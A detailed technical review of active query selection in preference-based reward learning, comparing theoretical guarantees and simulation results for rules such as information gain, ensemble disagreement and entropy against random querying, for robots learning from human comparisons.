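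G-optimal design uses the same matrix, but minimises the largest uncertainty in the predicted reward difference of any pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argued that neither design is well suited to predicting which option a person prefers. Suppose the robot estimates the reward difference of one pair at 3, give or take 2, and that of another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less certain, but its whole range, from 1 to 5, is positive, so it is already clear which option is better. The second range, from −0.3 to 0.7, includes zero, so either option could be better. Their greedy rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty, and the robot asks about the pair with the highest score. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the robot asks about the second.

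They showed how much this can matter with $d$ pairs that each test one feature. All the true weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. A greedy rule based on G-optimal design needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers to determine every preference, whereas theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 features and a last weight of 0.1, this is 2,000 answers compared with 120, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The G-optimal rule, a standard active method, is hardly better than random querying in this example because it spreads its questions almost evenly over the features, as uniform sampling would.

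Of the 120 answers, 100 go towards finding out whether the least important weight is positive or negative. This makes sense if the aim is to predict every preference correctly, but a robot that gets a weight of 0.1 wrong will usually lose little reward.

Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound on the number of answers that any method needs to predict every preference reliably. The leading term in the bound for their more elaborate algorithm matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest true reward difference. By their formula, the constant is about 1.2 if this difference is 2, 7 if it is 4, and 51 if it is 6.

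At the end, that algorithm repeats every question from its main phase, because the proof uses a formula for the final uncertainty that is valid only for questions that don't depend on earlier answers. People would find this tedious and might repeat their mistakes. The version that Zhao and Jun tested in simulation reused the earlier answers instead.

That simulation had 15 features and 100 pairs, 40 of which were nearly tied. Their algorithm determined more of the preferences with confidence than any of the five alternatives. The worst alternative, a simple active rule that always picks the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference, did significantly worse than random querying. It kept selecting the nearly tied pairs, whose feature differences shared a component, so its queries gave little information about the rest.

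### What greedy selection guarantees

A robot that picks the best next query, without planning further ahead, may miss a better sequence. Mathematicians can prove a limit on this loss if the score is adaptively submodular, which means that the expected benefit of a query never grows as more answers come in. Volume removal has this property under certain assumptions. For example, a query that would remove half the volume now can later remove only half of what is left.

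Bıyık and Sadigh used an earlier proof by Sadigh and colleagues to derive a guarantee for batches of $b$ queries. With $b \ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, greedy selection removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the logarithm is about 3. To remove 95% as much volume as the best strategy removes with 20 queries, greedy selection then needs at most about 60 queries if the robot asks one at a time, and 600 if it asks in batches of ten. The second figure is very pessimistic, because the proof assumes that only the best query in each batch removes any volume.

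For the guarantee, Bıyık and Sadigh also explicitly assume that three sources of error can be ignored. The robot considers only a sample of the possible trajectories, simplifies the formula for how people answer, and represents the posterior by a limited number of samples.

A more basic limitation is that the guarantee is about the volume removed, not what the robot learns. As explained earlier, a robot that always showed the same trajectory twice would satisfy the guarantee perfectly but learn nothing. The theorem also doesn't compare greedy selection with random querying, which may do well too if most pairs in the pool are informative. This kind of guarantee doesn't extend to information gain either.

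### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Skipping predictable questions worked well in the example with one weight, and similar rules have guarantees when answers are noisy. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, studied a learner that faces a new situation in each round and must pick a good option. It pairs the option that looks best with one drawn uniformly at random, and asks a person which is better only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

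The learner calculates this uncertainty from the feature differences it has already asked about:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \sqrt{\psi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \psi}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{asked}} \psi_i \psi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small starting value that makes the formula work before the first question. If a single feature always differs by one unit, the uncertainty after $n$ questions is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner stops asking after about $1/\Gamma^2$ questions. With $d$ features, the limit on the number of questions is about $d/\Gamma^2$.

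The right threshold depends on the gap $\Delta$, which is the smallest amount of reward that the learner can lose by picking an option other than the best. To avoid such a loss, the learner has to set $\Gamma$ at about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$. The number of questions is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\Gamma^2} \approx \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

again leaving out logarithmic factors. This number doesn't grow with the number of rounds, whereas a learner that asked in every round would never stop. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap quadruples the limit.

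A designer can't use this formula to set a query budget, because it leaves out constants that may be large. The designer also has to know $\Delta$ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggested trying several values if it is unknown, but each trial would require more answers from real people. And if two routes are almost equally good, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the limit is very large, even though it hardly matters which route the robot takes.

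They also adapted the method to train a language model. It used about 32,000 human preference labels instead of 62,000 and scored slightly higher on average across six benchmarks. But this version also trained on its own predictions where it was confident, and they noted that their analysis doesn't apply to it.

### A reward model of the wrong form

The results for reward models with shared features assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If this assumption is wrong, a robot that chooses its queries can settle on a poor model and never ask the questions that would correct it.

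In the example with one weight, suppose the person cares much more about their own safety than about the laptop, so the true $\theta$ is 0.9. They should choose route X whenever the threshold is below 0.9. But in the pairs with thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, route X passes over the person's phone, which the robot's features don't record, so the person chooses route Y.

The halving strategy starts with a threshold of 0.5. The person chooses Y, so the robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its next questions have thresholds of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and it gradually settles on 0.45. It never again asks about a threshold above 0.5. Its model predicts the wrong answer for the 35% of pairs with thresholds between 0.55 and 0.9.

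A robot that asks enough random questions and picks the value of $\theta$ that contradicts the fewest answers will settle close to 0.9. It then makes mistakes only on the pairs that involve the phone, which are 10% of the total. No value of $\theta$ can fit every answer, but random queries lead to the one that fits the pool best. They are less efficient than chosen queries when the model has the right form, but safer when it doesn't.

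### An approximate posterior

A robot can also overlook a useful question because its set of reward models is too small. Suppose that models with 20% of the posterior probability predict a different answer from the rest. A random sample of three models includes none from this 20% about half the time (0.8³, or 51%), so the sampled models all agree. With a sample of 1,000 models, this practically never happens.

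These figures may be too optimistic for an ensemble of neural networks, because training doesn't sample networks from the true posterior. The guarantees for greedy selection don't cover this case.

### A pool that changes with the policy

Jamieson and Nowak assumed a fixed set of objects, but a robot in training keeps producing new trajectories. If an untrained robot's movements yield only pairs with thresholds below 0.2, comparisons cannot show whether $\theta$ is 0.3 or 0.9, however the pairs are selected.

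Training can also reduce the advantage of active querying. When decisive behaviour becomes more common, rising from 1% to 30% of segments, the share of random pairs with exactly one segment that shows it rises from 2% to 42%. But if the robot learns to behave that way 99% of the time, the share falls back to 2%.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, proved guarantees for a robot whose policy changes between queries. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles on one way of doing the task, so their method compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It draws random reward models that fit the answers so far, and asks the person only if the models disagree enough about the difference in reward between the two trajectories.

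A stricter condition for asking reduces the number of queries but also the reward. Over $T$ rounds, their algorithm can keep the total regret on the order of $T^{1-\beta}$ with about $T^{2\beta}$ queries, where the designer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and one half. If we count only these powers of $T$, 10,000 rounds with $\beta$ at one half give a regret of 100 and a query in every round. Lowering $\beta$ to one quarter raises the regret to 1,000 and reduces the queries to 100. An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in terms of $T$.

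The other factors in the bound can be enormous. One of them is the square of a quantity $\kappa$, which measures how little an answer reveals when one trajectory is far better than the other. For the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, Wu and Sun give

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}.$$

$\kappa$ is about 22,000 for ten steps and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 50. Scaling the rewards so that the totals for any two trajectories differ by at most 1 would reduce $\kappa$ to about 5. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then pick the better trajectory at most 73% of the time, even when the worse one spills the coffee.

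## Simulations with a fixed supply of trajectories

Researchers can measure the effect of query selection by keeping everything else the same. In most of the simulations below, they generated or recorded all the trajectories before asking the first question. The simulated teacher's answers then change the reward model and, with active querying, the choice of the next question, but not the set of available pairs.

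Random and active querying can therefore use the same pool, teacher and test questions. Zhou and Biyik also ran both with the same 12 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so each active run could be compared with a random-query run that had the same seed. If the active runs consistently end with better reward models, the choice of queries must be the reason.

This design leaves out exploration. If every recorded route for the mug passes within 20 centimetres of the person, neither strategy can reveal whether the person would prefer 50. A robot that trains while it asks might learn from early answers that more distance is better, try wider routes and so produce the missing pairs. But recorded data often contain skilled movements that a robot in training would first have to learn. For a pen-twirling task, Zhou and Biyik used recordings of a human operator and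 of an expert policy. An advantage for active querying in these simulations could therefore grow or disappear when a robot has to produce its own trajectories.

### Rewards with hand-chosen features

Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories once and used them in every simulation. The robot had to learn the weights of a few features, which in the driving task were the distance to the nearest lane, the speed, the heading and the distance to other cars. They measured success by the alignment between the learned and true weights. They compared random queries with four ways of choosing batches of ten queries, and with the method of Sadigh and colleagues, which synthesises one query at a time. All the active methods used volume removal.

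One test used an artificial system whose random trajectories covered the range of every feature evenly. The teacher's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model. Over ten runs, synthesising one query at a time worked best and random querying worst. Among the batch methods, taking the ten highest-scoring pairs was the least effective, and the three methods that also spread the queries out did significantly better (p < 0.05).

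This system should suit random querying, because no kind of pair is rare. Bıyık and Sadigh attributed random querying's poor results to redundant questions. This fits the earlier mathematical example, where the robot can soon predict the answers to most random questions.

In the other five tasks the teacher never made mistakes, which favours active querying. The batch methods again learned faster than random querying. The one-at-a-time method, however, did poorly at landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that its numerical search had stopped at mediocre queries. The batch methods avoided this problem because they scored pairs from the fixed pool. In these two tasks, a good supply of candidates apparently mattered more than updating the model after every answer.

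The one-at-a-time method was also slow. The table gives the average computing time per query. The batches come from the method that discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar candidates until ten remain.

| Task | Features | One query at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 6 | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Driving up a hill | 3 | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
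| Swimming | 3 | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing a ball | 4 | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

If a person answers in four seconds, each query in a batch takes about 8 to 10 seconds in total, while a query from the slower method takes 83 to 193 seconds. The slower method would finish sooner only if it needed a ninth to a twenty-fourth as many questions, depending on the task. Part of the gap arises because the slower method synthesises queries instead of searching a pool. Bıyık and Sadigh argued that a one-at-a-time method would still be slow with a pool, because it would have to sample the posterior again after every answer.

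These experiments may also have avoided the main weakness of volume removal, its preference for identical trajectories. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the Bradley-Terry probability with

$$\min\big(1,\, e^{R(A)-R(B)}\big).$$

For two identical trajectories, this formula gives both answers a value of 1, so neither removes any volume. If the program also used it to score queries, an identical pair would get the lowest possible score instead of the highest.

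*Asking Easy Questions* found that information gain consistently outperformed volume removal, so Biyik and colleagues adopted it when they extended the batch experiments in 2024. They added a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has seven controls, and described its reward with four features: the average and final distances to a target object and the average distances to a table and an obstacle. They again compared one-at-a-time, batch and random selection, and reported that the determinantal point process gave the best learning performance of their batch methods. They measured held-out log-likelihood as well as alignment because other researchers had pointed out drawbacks of alignment.

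Active querying is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of three to six features, because the robot can draw 1,000 sets of weights and calculate the reward of any trajectory by multiplication. With a more flexible reward model, even calculating the predictions of each candidate reward function takes more work. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) avoided sampling a Gaussian process many times for each trajectory. They found the most probable reward function, fitted a bell-shaped distribution around it (a Laplace approximation), and derived a formula for information gain from the distribution's means and variances. They reported that their method learned from less data than the alternatives they tested. They also warned that neural networks have so many parameters that active querying can become infeasible or lose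 its advantage.

### Neural networks and recorded data

Shin and colleagues tested active querying with neural networks on collections of recorded movements. They first trained reward networks on preferences between random pairs of movements. Their program then chose further queries in rounds. Finally, it labelled every recorded step with the learned reward and trained a policy on these labels, without letting the robot try anything. This is called offline reinforcement learning.

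Before comparing queries, they checked whether the reward mattered at all. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward, and trained the robot again. On many datasets it did about as well as with the true reward. Their training method, advantage-weighted regression, explains why. It imitates the recorded actions, but gives each one the weight

$$e^{(\text{return}\, -\, V)/\beta},$$

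where $V$ is the return the robot expects from that state and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, the return and $V$ are both zero, so every action gets a weight of 1 and the robot simply copies the recordings. If an expert made the recordings, copying them works well.

The most informative results come from the five of the 17 datasets where performance fell by at least 20% without a useful reward. The scores below set a random policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 100. The second column is calculated from the returns the paper lists for the better of the two uninformative rewards, except for the kitchen tasks, where the paper rounds the returns too coarsely. The 75 for those tasks comes from the 25% loss the paper reports.

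| Dataset | No useful reward | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random movements | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
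| Kitchen tasks | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

The results for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, come from 200 queries, the first 50 of them random. The small maze took 10 queries and the medium maze 15, five of them random in each case.

Ensemble disagreement scored 15 to 25 points higher than random querying on four of the five datasets, but 21 points lower on merging traffic. The claim in the paper's closing discussion that ensemble disagreement beat random querying on all five is therefore wrong. Dropout mostly did worse than random querying.

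Shin and colleagues also tested 11 datasets on which a reward made little difference. Over all 16 datasets, ensemble disagreement beat random querying on 14 and ensemble information gain on 10. The wins on the additional 11 are weak evidence. On one set of recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, disagreement scored 93.6 and random querying 90.4, but a reward with no information about preferences would have done better, scoring about 104.

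Each score is an average of only three runs, so a single unusual run can have a large effect. An appendix gives the interquartile mean, which puts two thirds of the weight on the middle run. By this measure, disagreement beats random querying on all 15 datasets in the appendix, which do not include merging traffic, but by less than two points on seven of them. The lead shrinks from 15 points to less than one in the medium maze, and from 18 to about two on the half-cheetah dataset. Of the four leads in the table above, only the one on the kitchen tasks grows, from 25 points to 63. Disagreement therefore outperforms random querying fairly consistently, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

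### The size of the first batch

Shin and colleagues also varied the number of initial random queries on the half-cheetah dataset, trying 25, 50 and 100, each followed by rounds of ten queries. Choosing queries by disagreement did better than random querying in every case, with the largest lead at 50 initial queries, where the average returns were 41.6 and 34.2 respectively. They suggested that 25 answers were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements were meaningful, while 100 random answers were already enough to train a good reward model.

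This explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. The returns of 41.6 and 34.2 are close compared with the −285.8 that a random policy gets on this task. On the scale from 0 to 100, the two returns are 101.6 and 99.3.

The number of queries per round had no clear effect either. With 50 initial queries, selecting by disagreement gave returns of 31.1, 41.6 and 32.5 for rounds of 5, 10 and 20 queries. The drop from 10 to 20 is unexpected, since asking more queries per round should not make the reward model worse. Shin and colleagues noted that they had tuned the rest of the training for rounds of 10, so the lead at the default settings may be larger than another designer would see.

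### Better predictions and worse policies

The same paper measured how often the reward models predicted which of two held-out trajectories was better. After ten rounds, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement gave more accurate models than choosing them at random on all six datasets. Accuracy was 78% with disagreement and 69% with random queries in the medium maze, and 94% and 87% on the half-cheetah dataset. The gain was smallest on the kitchen tasks, where random querying already reached about 98%.

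These more accurate models did not always produce better policies. In the merging traffic simulation, disagreement raised accuracy from 84% to 88%, but the policy's score fell from 110.1 to 89.0. On the kitchen tasks, dropout with disagreement had the highest accuracy, 99%, and the lowest policy score, 48.5. Accuracy measures only whether a model ranks the right trajectory higher, not whether it gets the size of the difference right. Those sizes matter in training because they determine how strongly the policy prefers one action to another.

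Shin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with conservative Q-learning, which learns how good each action is and deliberately underestimates actions missing from the recordings. Random querying then beat ensemble disagreement in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 in the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the medium one. Ensemble information gain beat both, with 100.4 and 115.4. A policy score therefore reflects the training method as well as the queries, and three runs are too few to separate the two effects.

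The comparison is also weak because all four active methods are compared with a single column of random results, although two use an ensemble of seven networks and two use one network with dropout. In at least two of the comparisons, the learner must therefore differ as well as the queries. When dropout does worse than random querying, the cause could be poorly chosen queries or a worse learner.

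### Five ways of estimating uncertainty

Zhou and Biyik avoided this problem by testing a random and an active version of each learner. They used 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, pen twirling and maze navigation. For each dataset, they drew queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs of segments and tested the learners on another 3,000 pairs. Each segment lasted 50 steps. The teacher answered according to the Bradley-Terry model and gave the wrong answer roughly 5 to 15% of the time. Every run began with eight labelled pairs, followed by 60 queries.

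The reward models were small neural networks, and the active versions chose queries by information gain. The five learners differed in how they estimated their uncertainty about the network's weights:

- The ensemble trained five networks from different random starting weights.
- Dropout trained one network and switched off 30% of its units at random for each prediction.
- The Laplace method trained one network and fitted a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. The distribution was wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affected how well the network explained the answers.
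- Last-layer MCMC trained the whole network normally, then took samples of the final layer's weights by a random walk that visits likely values more often.
- PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's own method, limited the network's changes to 200 directions and tracked its uncertainty about those.

To find the 200 directions, PreferenceEKF trains a network on the eight initial pairs and records how its weights move. It then keeps an estimate of the position along each direction, together with a 200 by 200 table of uncertainties. An extended Kalman filter updates both after each answer. The estimate changes by

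$$K \times (\text{answer} - \text{predicted probability}),$$

where the answer is 1 or 0 and $K$ is larger for directions about which the robot is more uncertain. If the model gave the first segment a probability of 0.9 and the teacher chose it, the error is only 0.1 and the estimate barely moves. If the teacher chose the other segment, the error is −0.9 and the correction is nine times as large. The "extended" filter approximates the curved Bradley-Terry formula by a straight line near the current estimate. It needs only the newest answer for each update, while the other four methods train again on all the answers so far.

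Zhou and Biyik summarised each run by the normalised area under its curve of held-out log-likelihood. The first two columns below are from their statistical test of whether active querying was better. The last two show each version's average relative to active PreferenceEKF. These averages were calculated by subtraction from the reported differences, so they can be off by about 0.01.

| Learner | Active minus random | p-value | Active | Random |
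|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

Active querying clearly helped the ensemble, last-layer MCMC and the Laplace method. If the area is an average over the queries, the ensemble's gain of 0.12 means that it typically gave the actual answers about 13% higher probability. Dropout did slightly worse with active querying. For PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik concluded that active querying performed on par with random querying. The p-value of 0.077 doesn't rule out a real benefit, but the estimated benefit is small.

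The paper's main text says that with information gain, the active version of every method did at least as well as its random version. The table is barely consistent with this, because the test doesn't show that active querying made dropout worse. An appendix makes the stronger claim that every active version outperformed its random version. The table contradicts this for dropout and doesn't establish it for PreferenceEKF.

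### Other acquisition functions

Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with disagreement and with predictive entropy as the selection rule. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were still the best learners, but neither learner did better with these rules than with random queries. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

The poor result for entropy is unsurprising, because the teacher made most of its mistakes on pairs with similar rewards, where a well-trained model is also uncertain. Entropy does not separate this noise from what the robot could still learn. Disagreement should do better, and PreferenceEKF with disagreement matched or beat the other methods on most datasets. It failed badly on two, the human recordings of pen twirling and one of the mazes, which pulled down its average. A designer with only one task to learn risks such a failure even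 with a rule that works well on most tasks.

Shin and colleagues concluded that ensemble disagreement was the best choice, which seems to conflict with this ranking, but they judged the rules by policy scores. In their tests of prediction accuracy, disagreement and information gain were about equal. Disagreement did better in the small maze, information gain did better in the medium one, and the two were within about two percentage points of each other on the other four datasets. Their teacher also never made mistakes, so the experiment did little to test the main strength of information gain, which is avoiding questions with unreliable answers.

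### A better learner can leave less to gain

In the last two columns of the table, PreferenceEKF with random queries did about 0.04 better than the ensemble with actively chosen ones, a comparison that the tests of active against random querying do not show. A designer using an ensemble with random queries would have gained 0.12 by choosing the queries actively, but about 0.16 by switching to PreferenceEKF and keeping the queries random.

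Zhou and Biyik noted that PreferenceEKF often predicted much better than the other methods even before the first query. They suspected that the other methods had fitted the eight initial pairs too closely. The area under the curve includes this early advantage, so part of PreferenceEKF's lead did not come from the queries.

Active querying seems to need both a learner with room to improve and uncertainty estimates that point to useful questions. A strong learner may have less room because it gets more out of each random answer. Room to improve isn't enough by itself, though. The Laplace method was one of the weakest learners, but active querying added only 0.04, and dropout had just as much room but gained nothing. Dropout's uncertainty estimates were probably poor, since in a separate test with different numbers of samples its final predictions were on average no better than always guessing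 50%. The ensemble had both room to improve and useful uncertainty estimates. With only five learners, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The ensemble's size also affects the comparison. PreferenceEKF normally used 100 sampled models and the ensemble used five. When Zhou and Biyik gave every method five, PreferenceEKF was still the best. When they gave every method 100, in a smaller test with three seeds, the gap nearly closed. PreferenceEKF had a final log-likelihood of −0.26 and the ensemble −0.31, compared with −0.22 and −0.52 with five models each. But the ensemble's results did not improve steadily with size, and training 100 networks takes far more computing than training five.

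Choosing queries by information gain added about two seconds of computing per query for PreferenceEKF and about three and a half minutes for last-layer MCMC, the latter for a gain of 0.03. If people had been answering, most of them would have been better off with a larger number of random queries.

Zhou and Biyik also used recordings of five real robot arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. They paired successful attempts with failed ones and counted the successful attempt as preferred. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC again learned best. Even a random query from such a pool compares a success with a failure, whereas fewer than 10% of uniformly random pairs would do so if only 5% of attempts succeeded. Zhou and Biyik had therefore already done part of the selection when they built the pool, using knowledge of which attempts succeeded.

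In another experiment, the reward model learned from camera images in three tasks, starting with 150 labelled pairs instead of eight. The benefit of active querying varied between tasks, but over all three combined, the active version of PreferenceEKF did better than the random one. Images are harder to learn from than the exact positions and speeds used in the main experiment, so this would fit the idea that actively choosing queries helps more when answers to random queries leave more to learn. The result comes from only five seeds per task, and Zhou and Biyik described it as promising rather than established.

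## Simulations in which the robot trains while it asks

When a robot trains while it asks questions, each batch of answers also affects what it can ask about next. The answers change the reward model, the robot practises under the new rewards, and the movements it produces become candidates for the next batch of questions.

Random and active querying are harder to compare when the robot trains while it asks. With a fixed supply of trajectories, researchers can give both strategies the same candidates. During training, the strategies share a pool only until they ask different questions. Their reward models then differ, so their policies practise different movements, and by the tenth batch the two robots may have few movements in common. If active querying finishes ahead, it may have picked better pairs from each pool, or its early questions may have led to a better pool. A designer who only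 wants a trained robot doesn't need to separate these effects, but doing so helps predict whether the same rule will work on another task.

### How the pool changes

If the robot with the coffee mug still spills the coffee in nearly every segment, no pair in the pool can be used to learn how far the mug should pass from the laptop. An early answer that teaches the robot to hold the mug upright is therefore worth more than its information gain, because it makes later questions possible. The common acquisition functions don't include this benefit.

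Early answers can also lose their value as the robot's behaviour changes. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones carried enough weight. By the end, it had dropped the oldest 2,500 of 5,500 answers. With a fixed pool, there would be little reason to discard any.

Old movements often stay in the pool from which questions are drawn. Lee and colleagues describe a buffer that stores all the robot's experience. Their four-legged robot explored for 10,000 steps and then trained for 30,000 steps between question sessions. If the buffer keeps everything and the first session follows directly after exploration, it holds about 280,000 steps by the tenth session, only 11% of them from the latest stretch of training. With uniform sampling, most questions would be about movements the robot no longer makes,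 and only about 1% of pairs, or roughly two in a session of 200, would have both segments from the latest stretch.

### Disagreement and random queries in 2017

Christiano and colleagues were among the first to test query selection in this setting with neural networks. Their usual program drew ten candidate pairs for each question, had three reward models predict the answer for each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They then replaced this rule with uniform sampling and left the rest of the program unchanged.

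The test used simulated robots, with 700 answers per run and results averaged over five runs, and Atari games, with 5,500 answers per run and results averaged over three. A simulated teacher gave all the answers. The paper shows learning curves for each task and reports that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, but it doesn't name those tasks or say how much worse.

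Wrong answers cannot explain the loss, because this teacher always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Three networks may simply have been too few to estimate uncertainty well. The timing of the questions may also have contributed. On the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons showed movements of an untrained policy, at a stage when the networks' disagreements mean little. The networks may also have disagreed most about odd movements that were irrelevant to the task.

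Unlike many later experiments, this one separates the effect of how queries are chosen from the effect of averaging three models, because it included a version with three models and random queries. Christiano and colleagues also tested a version with a single reward model, which had to use random queries because disagreement can only be measured between models. Comparing only that version with the usual program would not have shown whether a difference came from the queries or from the averaging.

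Another of their tests changed the timing of the robot's questions. The robot asked them all at the beginning of training and then learned from the resulting reward model without further answers, and it did poorly. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only the part of the task that the early movements covered, and the policy then trained on that part.

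The 5,000 answers in this version of the Atari test would have been more than enough for many robot tasks, but they failed here because they were about behaviour that the program soon stopped producing. Spreading questions over training was clearly important, while choosing them by disagreement sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### A more varied pool to begin with

PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, begins with the exploration phase mentioned earlier. The robot's reward in this phase is

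$$r^{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \| s - s^{(k)} \|,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those already visited. If the robot has often been in a similar pose, this distance is small and so is the reward. A pose whose $k$-th neighbour is ten times as far away earns 2.3 more. The robot therefore learns to crouch, roll and stretch, although nobody has told it what the task is.

In the mug example, this could produce movements that pass the laptop at many different distances, some of them with the mug upright. A person could then express a preference about distance in the first session. However, the exploration reward doesn't depend on whether a movement is useful, so the robot would earn just as much reward for finding many different ways to drop the mug.

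PEBBLE also makes better use of past experience by recalculating the rewards for stored movements when the reward model changes. If the robot once earned 0.8 for leaning towards the laptop and new answers lower this to 0.2, it can learn from the old movement again with the corrected reward. Christiano and colleagues had used training methods that learn mainly from fresh experience, because those methods cope better with a changing reward.

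*B-Pref* compared PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 system. Both had the exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement, so the comparison was between training methods. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, with especially large gains for the robot arm.

Exploration can help either querying strategy. It makes random pairs more varied, which reduces the need to choose pairs actively. But it also gives an active rule more useful pairs to find, and the reward models more varied answers from which to estimate their uncertainty. PEBBLE's design doesn't determine which effect is larger, so this has to be tested in experiments.

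### Choosing questions for a four-legged robot

Lee and colleagues compared six query selection rules, using PEBBLE to train Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk. They ran each rule ten times, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries.

The rules for choosing queries were uniform sampling, ensemble disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids that shortlisted pairs by disagreement or entropy and then chose pairs spread across the shortlist. The entropy rule used a single prediction for each pair.

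Selecting queries by disagreement or entropy gave the best results. Rules based on coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. This is the clearest evidence for active querying when a robot trains while it asks, although it concerns one robot and one task. *B-Pref* tested its training methods on four tasks but reported the comparison of selection rules only for this one.

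The poor result for coverage seems to conflict with the batch experiments of Bıyık and Sadigh, where spreading queries out helped, but the two studies measured distance differently. Bıyık and Sadigh compared a few features that determined the reward, such as speed and distance to other cars. Lee and colleagues joined all the states of both segments into one long list of numbers and compared the lists. Two segments with the same walking gait can then be far apart just because one starts half a step later. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the left and right segments also changes the distance, but they expect this to matter little. Spreading queries out by this measure may show the person the same gait many times.

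Entropy's success is also surprising, because it was the weakest of three active rules in Zhou and Biyik's experiments with a fixed pool, and a similar rule did worse than random querying in Zhao and Jun's simulation. In both cases the teacher was unreliable on close pairs, which are the ones entropy selects. In the best-documented part of the *B-Pref* comparison, the teacher called close pairs equal and otherwise answered correctly, so close pairs caused ties but no mistakes. Entropy probably would not do as well with users who often guess.

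### Why ties did no harm

With 2,000 queries to the teacher that gives ties, the disagreement and entropy rules drew more ties than the other rules but still produced better walkers. Lee and colleagues expected uncertain pairs to give the reward model a lot of information. This can happen through the cross-entropy loss.

Training on an answer pushes the predicted reward difference between the two segments in proportion to the answer minus the predicted probability that the first segment is chosen. The answer is 1 if the first segment is chosen, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose three reward models give very different probabilities for the first segment: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A tie pushes the first model's prediction down and the third's up, each in proportion to 0.4, and leaves the second's unchanged. The predictions therefore move closer together, towards rating the segments as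 equally good.

With entropy, by contrast, a tie causes no push if the single model already gives a probability of 0.5, so the benefit must come from the pairs that are not ties. A clear choice on such a pair produces a push of 0.5, ten times the 0.05 from a correct prediction made with a probability of 0.95. A rule based on entropy can therefore still help when quite a few of its queries end in ties, if random queries would mostly return answers that the robot expected.

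Letting the teacher answer "equal" also matters. If two walks are equally good but the model overrates the first, that answer corrects the model. A teacher who has to choose might pick the first walk and strengthen the mistake.

Another result from the same paper fits this explanation. On Quadruped, the tie-giving teacher and the teacher who skips poor segments both produced better robots than the teacher who always picked the segment with the higher reward. That last teacher made no mistakes, but it gave a firm preference even when the difference in reward was tiny. Active querying probably suffers more from this than random querying because it finds more close pairs, so an interface for active querying should have an "about equal" button.

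### A mixed result for robot arms

Hejna and Sadigh compared choosing queries by disagreement with sampling them uniformly on simulated arm tasks, with five runs per method. Their reward models had already learned from answers about other tasks. Choosing by disagreement improved performance in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

They didn't explain the pattern, but it may be related to their query budgets. Half the queries were nearly enough for three of the tasks, so a difference between selection rules could easily go unnoticed there. Drawer opening was not one of the three, and it may have had few enough answers for the choice of queries to matter. The robot also has to grip the drawer's handle and then pull, so a random pair may seldom show one attempt getting further than the other.

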